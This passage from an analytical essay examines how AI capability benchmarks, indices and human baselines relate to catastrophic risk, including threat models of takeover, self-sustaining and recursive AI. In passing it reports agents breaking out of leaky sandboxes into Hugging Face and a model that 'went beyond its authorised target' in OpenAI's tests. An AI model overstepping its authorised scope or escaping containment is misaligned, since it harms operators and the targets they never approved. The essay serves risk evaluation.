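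They conclude that a sceptic can't use one bizarre mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, to show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which might look equally ridiculous to a creature that saw through them. An enthusiast also can't use a high score on an IQ test to show broad ability. In people, skill at the test's puzzles may go along with other skills, but this isn't guaranteed in a machine.

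### What a missing skill means for danger

By LeCun's ranking, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were less intelligent than a cat, which makes the attack an awkward case for the argument that such systems can't do harm. He told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about incidents like this, because the agents did what their operators had asked and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. He may be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, but the possibility of better containment doesn't support the claim that a system less intelligent than a cat is harmless.

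In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown University that the inability of today's AI agents to predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). An agent that can't foresee consequences is less likely to carry out a long-term plan to take control, but more likely to delete a hospital's records by accident.

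An evaluator who uses a missing skill as evidence of safety has to show that a specific route to catastrophe depends on that skill. This is sometimes possible. For example, a system that tried to survive without people would need to keep power stations running and replace broken machines. If robots can't do what an 8-year-old can, that route is closed for now unless people do the physical work. A cyber-attack doesn't require physical skills, though, and neither does helping a terrorist choose a pathogen, because the terrorist can do the physical work.

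An AI system that matches a cat's abilities isn't necessarily an existential risk either. A robot that could jump onto a shelf, remember where its food was and stalk a mouse would meet much of LeCun's standard without posing such a risk.

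## Test batteries scored against human adults

People can attempt the same tasks as AI systems under the same rules, so several groups of researchers have used human results to define "human level" as a number. Their choices of which tasks to include, how to combine the results and which people to use as the standard can each change that number a lot.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which also underlies most major intelligence tests, to list what such an adult can do. Psychologists built this theory by giving people many different tests and working out which results tend to rise and fall together. The paper derives ten domains from the theory, worth 10 points each for a total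 of 100, and scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that a closed can contains mouldy crisps | 0 | 7 |
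| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
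| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's weakest area was storing new long-term memories, where neither model earned a point. It also did badly on speed, vision and the other two kinds of memory. In memory retrieval, it earned none of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question in that test is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

Developers can work around some of these weaknesses by putting a user's whole history into the model's working memory each time, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because they are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason not to count them when deciding whether a system has an adult's abilities. It matters less when judging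 danger, because a system that relies on a workaround can still do harm. An evaluator would want to know whether the workaround is good enough for the harmful task.

The weights are also poorly suited to judging risk. Planning, which is part of one of Carlsmith's three conditions, is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. GPT-5 got the point, but the sample task, arranging a 14-day trip to three European cities around a meeting with a friend, is much easier than planning an operation that lasts for months and meets resistance. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

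Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks without fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores. As of August 2026, their website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, which scored 57%, several times.

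### What an average hides

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 90% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 81%

A system that scores 81% in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean as one that averages 81% but scores zero in one domain. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 81% for the first system and zero for the second. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system could score 90% on their own total with zero for memory storage, and it would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores.

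Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and recalculates the total. The objection is that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, although human abilities depend on each other. For instance, a person who can't hold a problem in working memory will also reason badly. Fourati uses a family of averages that treat weaknesses more or less harshly:

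M(p) = (average of s^p over the ten domains)^(1/p)

M(p) is the generalized mean, with exponent p, of the domain scores s, each of which runs from 0 to 1. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down almost to zero. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

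The new figure depends on how zeros are handled. Zeros would make some of these averages zero or undefined, so Fourati replaces each one with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero. A floor of 1% would be about as defensible, since nobody can measure memory to one part in a million. It would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its overall score to about 36%. The ranking of the two models is more reliable than either number.

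Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by noting that it is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while the arithmetic mean is much further away. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that an entry in a competition for solving such puzzles reached 91.25% in December 2026, which does not mean that it has 91% of an adult's abilities.

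GPT-5's ten scores can support any conclusion from "hardly general at all" to "fully human level", depending on how they are averaged. The appropriate average depends on the kind of danger. A system that had to survive and act by itself might fail because of its worst ability, so an evaluator should penalise weaknesses heavily, as Fourati does. But if people use the system as a tool, they can make up for its weaknesses and rely on its strengths. An evaluator would then want p far above 1, because M(p) moves towards the highest of the ten scores as p increases. With such a p, GPT-5 scores close to 100% because of its reading and mathematics.

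### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind has tried to avoid a single total score. Its 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework treated intelligence as having many dimensions and sorted systems by both performance and generality. The performance levels were based on percentiles of skilled adults. A "competent" system at least matched the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one at least matched the 90th percentile. But the framework didn't specify a set of tests for assigning systems to these levels.

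*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of testing that divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Handling a social situation, for example, requires perception, memory and reasoning.

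Evaluators would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The evaluators would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of these adults that the system outperforms on each faculty.

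The result is a profile of ten percentages. If a system outperformed 95% of people at reasoning but only 20% at learning, Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample covers the whole range of human ability.

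The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper belong to three hypothetical systems. They consider the existing tests insufficient, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests are public. In the accompanying blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon to build the missing tests.

The framework deliberately leaves out propensities, such as willingness to take risks, although Burnell and colleagues say these will significantly affect how safe a system is. They also say researchers still need to find out how weakness in each faculty affects real-world performance. Until they do, a profile has no established predictive validity even for ordinary work, let alone for catastrophes.

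Percentiles also can't rise once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, so its profile could stay at the maximum while it went from slightly better than the best person to a thousand times better.

### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC-AGI puzzles are narrower, because Chollet designed them to test learning rather than stored skill. Each puzzle in the first two versions showed a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver had to work out the rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports signs that leading models had seen a lot of this material in training. For example, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green, its colour in the ARC puzzles, although the testers had given it only numbers.

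The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by experimenting and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and these differ from the public ones so that practice on the public set helps little.

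To set the human standard, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score for a level is

level score = (baseline actions ÷ AI system's actions)²

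up to a cap slightly above the human baseline. If people typically need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. With 100 actions it would score 1%, though the testers stop a run well before that. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

When ARC Prize released the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A system that finished only the introductory level of each five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored about 6.7%, so these models failed at almost everything, including the introductory levels that the designers had made easy.

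GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 under the same kind of plain set-up. With OpenAI's software for managing the model's memory, Astra reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model worked out how a game behaved, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

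The newest results are from December 2026. Faisal reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the company's software. The research group Tufa Labs won the separate prize competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Entrants to that competition must publish their solutions, which can run without an internet connection, so this level of skill is not limited to the largest companies' products.

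A score below 1% in March would have been a poor reason to feel reassured about what systems could do by the autumn. Scores near zero gave little indication of how close the models were to solving the games, partly because an agent that hasn't worked out the rules gets no credit for being nearly right. Within six months, the test lost most of its ability to distinguish between the best systems, whereas the first ARC-AGI puzzles stayed useful for about five years.

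ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. The games require a system to explore and to pursue a goal that nobody has stated. Both abilities are relevant to agency, and an agent that has broken into an unfamiliar computer network would need them. But a wrong move in a game wastes only a few actions, while in a network it may alert the defenders, who can then change the rules. The games also don't show what a system would do with its abilities. Astra plays them far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet in OpenAI's tests it was Sol that went beyond its authorised target.

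### One model, two scores

OpenAI had already argued in July 2026 that the plain harness underestimated its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few short notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the game record once the record grew too long. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises earlier material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text.

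ARC Prize now reports results for both set-ups. Its standard harness lets every company's model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. Astra's scores varied with the harness and with how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
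| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning set to none still beat the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. TNW also corrects a popular comparison, which it had repeated itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

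It is hard to tell from the table how much of the performance is due to the model, because the gain from reasoning depends on the harness. Raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points in the standard harness but only about 2 in the adapter.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose how its parts work and partly because people use the whole system. They admit that, oddly, a model's intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This comparison fits some harnesses better than others. A calculator does part of the work, but the provider adapter mostly returns the model's own earlier reasoning to it. People playing the games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. By Firestone's rule that humans and machines should face similar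 limits, the adapter may make the comparison with people fairer, while the standard harness resembles a test of someone who remembers only what is in their notepad.

Other harnesses contain much more human help. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness apparently contained strategies that suited some games and not others, so the 97.1% does not show that the model has general ability. The adapter raised Astra's score across a large set of private games, which suggests that it helps more generally.

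Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that critics attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation, and that rival developers can't use the adapter. The rivals' lack of access is a good reason not to use the 99.9% to rank companies. Prompt optimisation doesn't explain the ARC result well, because OpenAI says it uses the same two memory settings in its ordinary products. But outsiders can't check everything a developer trained a model on, so they can't rule out that practice on similar games helped.

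Astra has no single intelligence score on this test, so for judging danger it seems best to treat capability as a property of a model in a particular set-up and to publish the set-up with every score. A safety assessment can also go out of date without any change to the model. If a company tests a model in a harness that discards its reasoning, and customers run it in one that keeps it, the customers will have a much more capable system than the company tested.

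### Which people to compare with

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, because many people gave up or used more actions than the baseline. A system that scored 60% could therefore be above the average person and still look well short of human level.

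The other tests use different standards. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, a score of 100% represents a person who has mastered every area on their list, which is more than an ordinary university degree requires. Burnell and colleagues compare a system with the whole range of adults who finished secondary school, and criticise earlier tests for lacking robust comparisons with real people. "Human level" could therefore mean the level of a typical tester, a median adult or an unusually accomplished one, and a system might meet the first standard years before the last.

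Experts are a more natural comparison for a dangerous skill than a representative sample of adults. In a sample of a thousand adults, there may be nobody who can hack into a well-defended bank. A system that had learned a little about hacking could outperform 99% of the sample, and so could the best hacking system in the world. The percentile would reach its maximum before the skill became dangerous. To judge the risk to a bank, an evaluator needs to compare the system with professional attackers and the people who defend the bank.

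To judge the risk that a system could help an amateur, it is useful to compare amateurs who have the system with amateurs who have only a search engine. Judging the risk of a takeover would require comparing the system with an organisation or a government, which it would have to overcome, and a single adult's score is a poor substitute for that comparison.

A test score also doesn't show whether someone could afford to use the ability on a large scale. Astra's run at maximum effort in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. At those prices, replacing a thousand people with a thousand copies of Astra would be expensive for this kind of task. But prices can fall quickly, and the adapter run, which scored better, already cost about a quarter less.

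### Dangers before and after human level

Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their AGI score as a danger threshold. They list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. A "pandemic AI" could engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens. A "cyberwarfare AI" could design and carry out multi-stage attacks on targets such as energy grids and banks. A "self-sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and a "recursive AI" could develop better AI without human help.

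Because AI systems' abilities are so uneven, some dangerous capabilities could come well before human level overall. An attack on an electricity grid doesn't require recognising a rhythm, recalling a film or judging a voice, but lacking those abilities would lower a system's total score. GPT-5 already had full marks in reading, writing and mathematics when its total was 57%. An evaluator who waited for a total of 100% would be waiting for the slowest of the ten domains, which might have nothing to do with the attack.

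Other dangers could arise long after a system scores 100%. The world already has many well-educated adults, and hardly any of them could start a pandemic or take over a country, so one AI system with similar abilities would make little difference. It would become more dangerous if its owner could run a million copies or make it work a hundred times faster, but the AGI score gives no credit for either because each domain is capped at 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out physical skills, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to sustain itself without people to do physical work.

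Recursive AI is the hardest case to judge by comparison with human adults. AI research relies heavily on programming, mathematics and planning experiments, which are closer to the strengths of current models than to their weaknesses. A system that could do all of this research without human help might then quickly improve the abilities it still lacked. Its total score would rise slowly for years and then very fast, and the fast rise could begin while the system still failed some tests, such as telling which of two notes is higher.

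## Statistical indices built from many benchmarks

The designers of a test for human adults have to decide how much each ability counts. A statistical index instead bases the weights on the pattern in many models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It requires no human baseline, and its scale doesn't stop at human level. Whether the index is useful for judging danger depends largely on why the scores rise and fall together.

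### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Factor analysis summarises such patterns. The analyst makes a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test, calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and looks for a hidden quantity, called the first factor, that would account for as much of the shared variation as possible. If the leftover variation still has a clear pattern, the analyst adds a second factor.

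Principal component analysis is a close relative that doesn't separate shared variation from measurement error. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If ten tests are uncorrelated, the share is 10%, so the first component is no better a summary than any single test. The share rises to 55% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 82% with 0.8. A large share therefore shows that the tests rise and fall together, but doesn't explain why.

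### General factors across language models

In an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, and a single score would have hidden this trade-off. The statistical fit was poor, partly because the study covered only 29 models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced a similar grouping.

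Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They had expected four groups of abilities below the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading. All the tests used text and none covered spatial ability, so the general factor may look stronger than it would in a broader set. They also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

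*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a strong general factor, as did Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which examined how the factor changed over time.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three | 82% for all three together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one smaller | 66% for the general factor |
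| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods and tests. They are also inflated because newer models are better at almost everything, which would make tests correlate even if scores on different tests were unrelated among models released in the same month. Krakauer therefore predicted each model's scores from its release date and analysed only how far the actual scores were above or below the predictions. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

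Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On a set of four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four later models, from the period when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The drop may be a sign of specialisation but, as Krakauer accepts, four models are far too few to show it. Four models can differ from each other in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

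His other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests then became negative, and the average was −0.24. The subtraction would produce an average of about −0.25 whatever the models were like, because when five tests count about equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

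### Why the factor may not be an ability

A factor describes differences between AI systems and need not correspond to anything inside any one of them. Suppose every system consisted of two unconnected programs, one for law and one for chemistry. If rich developers improved both programs and poor developers improved neither, scores in law and chemistry would correlate almost perfectly. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor, even though no system used the same ability for both subjects.

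Psychologists have argued since Spearman about whether a real capacity causes the statistical pattern in test scores. Krakauer calls the pattern "psychometric g" and the capacity "psychological g". According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025), researchers who believe in a single universal capacity tend to see superintelligence as the main danger, while those who believe in many separate capacities expect different threats in different fields. A high correlation between benchmarks can't show which group is right, because both can explain it.

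Among language models, the most obvious alternative explanation is size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a proxy for size. In Kearns's statistical model, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor then disappeared, and the estimated capabilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that ignored measurement error.

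An index that is a proxy for model size can still help forecast dangerous skills, but not in a small model trained intensively to write malware.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken the same tests, but AI developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that gets around this problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the original method, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

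score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The curve is logistic, so it rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50% and slowly again near 100%.

A computer estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from the scores. It starts with the same values for all models and all benchmarks, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but the rest can still be compared indirectly through models tested on several benchmarks.

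Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and a new model only a hard one. A third model has taken both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Let both slopes be 0.1 and the third model's capability be 140. By the formula, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and the hard one 150. If the old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, its capability is 130. If the new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, its capability is 160. The new model is therefore 30 points ahead, although the two never took the same test. In practice the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them takes many more scores.

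The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

### What a point means

GPT-4 has an index value of 125.8, according to data that Epoch AI published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra gives it 167. Astra is 41 points ahead, but this doesn't make it a third more capable, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, GPT-4 would have about 26 points and Astra 67. The gap would still be 41 points, or roughly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

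The number of correct answers that a point represents also varies. GPT-5 mini, at one of its settings, has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on a mathematics test for strong school students and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, according to data in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The effect on the odds of a correct answer also differs between benchmarks. By the formula, a gain of 41 points multiplies those odds by about 27 on WeirdML and by more than 5,000 on ARC-AGI.

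Epoch AI says that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right about the size of a gain, but it matters less for ranking AI systems. It is a serious problem for setting a danger threshold, because the method doesn't connect a value such as 170 to an amount of harm.

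Index values are also uncertain. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4.

A single number predicts benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A separate analysis of almost the same data found a second component that combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, which its author named "Claudiness".

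The choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions. They think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### Scales based on what a task requires

An index value gives the same forecast for every question in a benchmark. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues proposed a more detailed method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*. They wrote 18 scales for how much a question demands of something, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model then rated thousands of questions on each scale. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time.

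Zhou and colleagues then trained a program to predict from these ratings whether a system would answer a particular question correctly. It predicted results on new tasks and benchmarks better than programs that worked directly from the text. The method can also help explain why a system fails. For example, one system might get a legal question wrong because it lacks the legal knowledge, and another because it loses track of a long document.

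Predicting a system's performance on individual questions could be more useful than an index for judging danger. An evaluator could rate each step of a cyber-attack and predict which ones are beyond the system, without asking it to carry out the attack. But predictions about separate steps don't show whether the system would notice a mistake in one step and recover from it later.

A single average can also hide how reliable a system is. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) describes two systems with the same average score, one of which fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The paper proposes measuring generality by how success changes as tasks get harder. By this definition, a system that succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then fails is more general than one whose successes are scattered. Such a system would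 also be easier to assess for risk, because an evaluator could infer from its failures at moderately hard tasks that it would fail at harder ones.

### Capability and safety scores

Another way to test how well a general score indicates danger is to compare it with scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined several ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score for each model, then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

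Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. One example is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. A developer could make a model more capable and present its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and recommend that safety researchers look for measures that don't simply rise with capability.

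On a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, by contrast, more capable models were less safe because they knew more. This is some evidence that a general score helps predict dangerous knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that the score helps predict dangerous actions, because the benchmark used multiple-choice questions.

Propensities are harder to infer from general capability. Ren and colleagues found no such close link for a benchmark that records unethical behaviour in text-based games. In OpenAI's tests, Astra overstepped its targets less often than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. A rising index is therefore weak evidence of whether models are becoming more or less willing to do harm.

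### Detecting faster progress

An index could still serve as a warning if it showed that progress was speeding up. Progress might speed up if AI systems began to do much of the research that improves them, which is how Good's intelligence explosion would start.

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when no acceleration had occurred, it still raised an alarm in 38% of cases on average. If 20 out of 100 periods contained a real acceleration and the method caught them all, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

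In the real data, the best models' capabilities had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Epoch connects this acceleration with the rise of reasoning models. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also began growing faster that year. The forum post on y-axes suggests that both changes could come from a shared measurement problem, because people design benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

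In April 2026, Anthropic included results from its own version of Epoch's index in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time (Anthropic, 2026). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, explains that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its values aren't directly comparable with those of the public index.

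Anthropic fitted one straight line to the index before a chosen model and another after it, then divided the second slope by the first. If the index had risen by 15 points a year before that model and 30 afterwards, the ratio would be 2. According to *Overview*, from the same notes, the ratio for Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its position on the index uncertain.

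Anthropic attributed the bend to particular advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from AI, according to a passage of the card that andsoitis posted on a discussion site. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The index can't confirm the explanation, because it would bend the same way whether people or AI made the advances. Outsiders would need the company's research records to check it. The cause also matters less to people who have to defend against new capabilities, since they have less time to prepare either way.

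*Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the jump was temporary or the start of a faster trend, which can't be determined from a single model.

### When cyber skills moved ahead of the index

Mythos Preview also shows how a general index can miss a change in one dangerous ability. In spring 2026, it was close to the existing trend on Epoch's public index. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the model's cyber abilities were above trend. *How good is Mythos?* reports that it was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of one of the institute's simulated attacks.

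The difference arises mainly from which benchmarks the index includes. Suppose a model performs like one with 155 points on most benchmarks, but like one with 165 on cyber benchmarks. If 2 of 40 equally weighted benchmarks test cyber skills, the model's overall value rises by only about half a point, far less than the usual uncertainty. Many cyber benchmarks aren't in Epoch's general index at all, so better scores on them don't affect it.

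Epoch has since built a separate cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which presents the index, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Writing an exploit is only part of an attack, so this index doesn't measure the whole danger either.

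Epoch AI puts its specialised indices on the same scale as its general one. A model that scores 155 overall and 165 in cyber security does as well on the cyber security tests as would be expected of a model that scores 165 overall. Evaluators can therefore treat a gap between the two scores as a warning that a dangerous skill has moved ahead of general ability. Epoch describes such indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security. Evaluators would need enough good benchmarks in persuasion or in planning laboratory work to notice a similar jump in those fields.

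## How long a task a system can complete

Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Most people have some idea of what a programmer can finish in an hour and what takes a month, so working time is easier to picture than a value of 170 on Epoch's index, which doesn't show what a system could get done. METR has also used the results to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

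### People with a time limit

Richard Ngo had proposed a definition of this kind two years earlier, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Under his definition, a system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies to the experts but not to the system.

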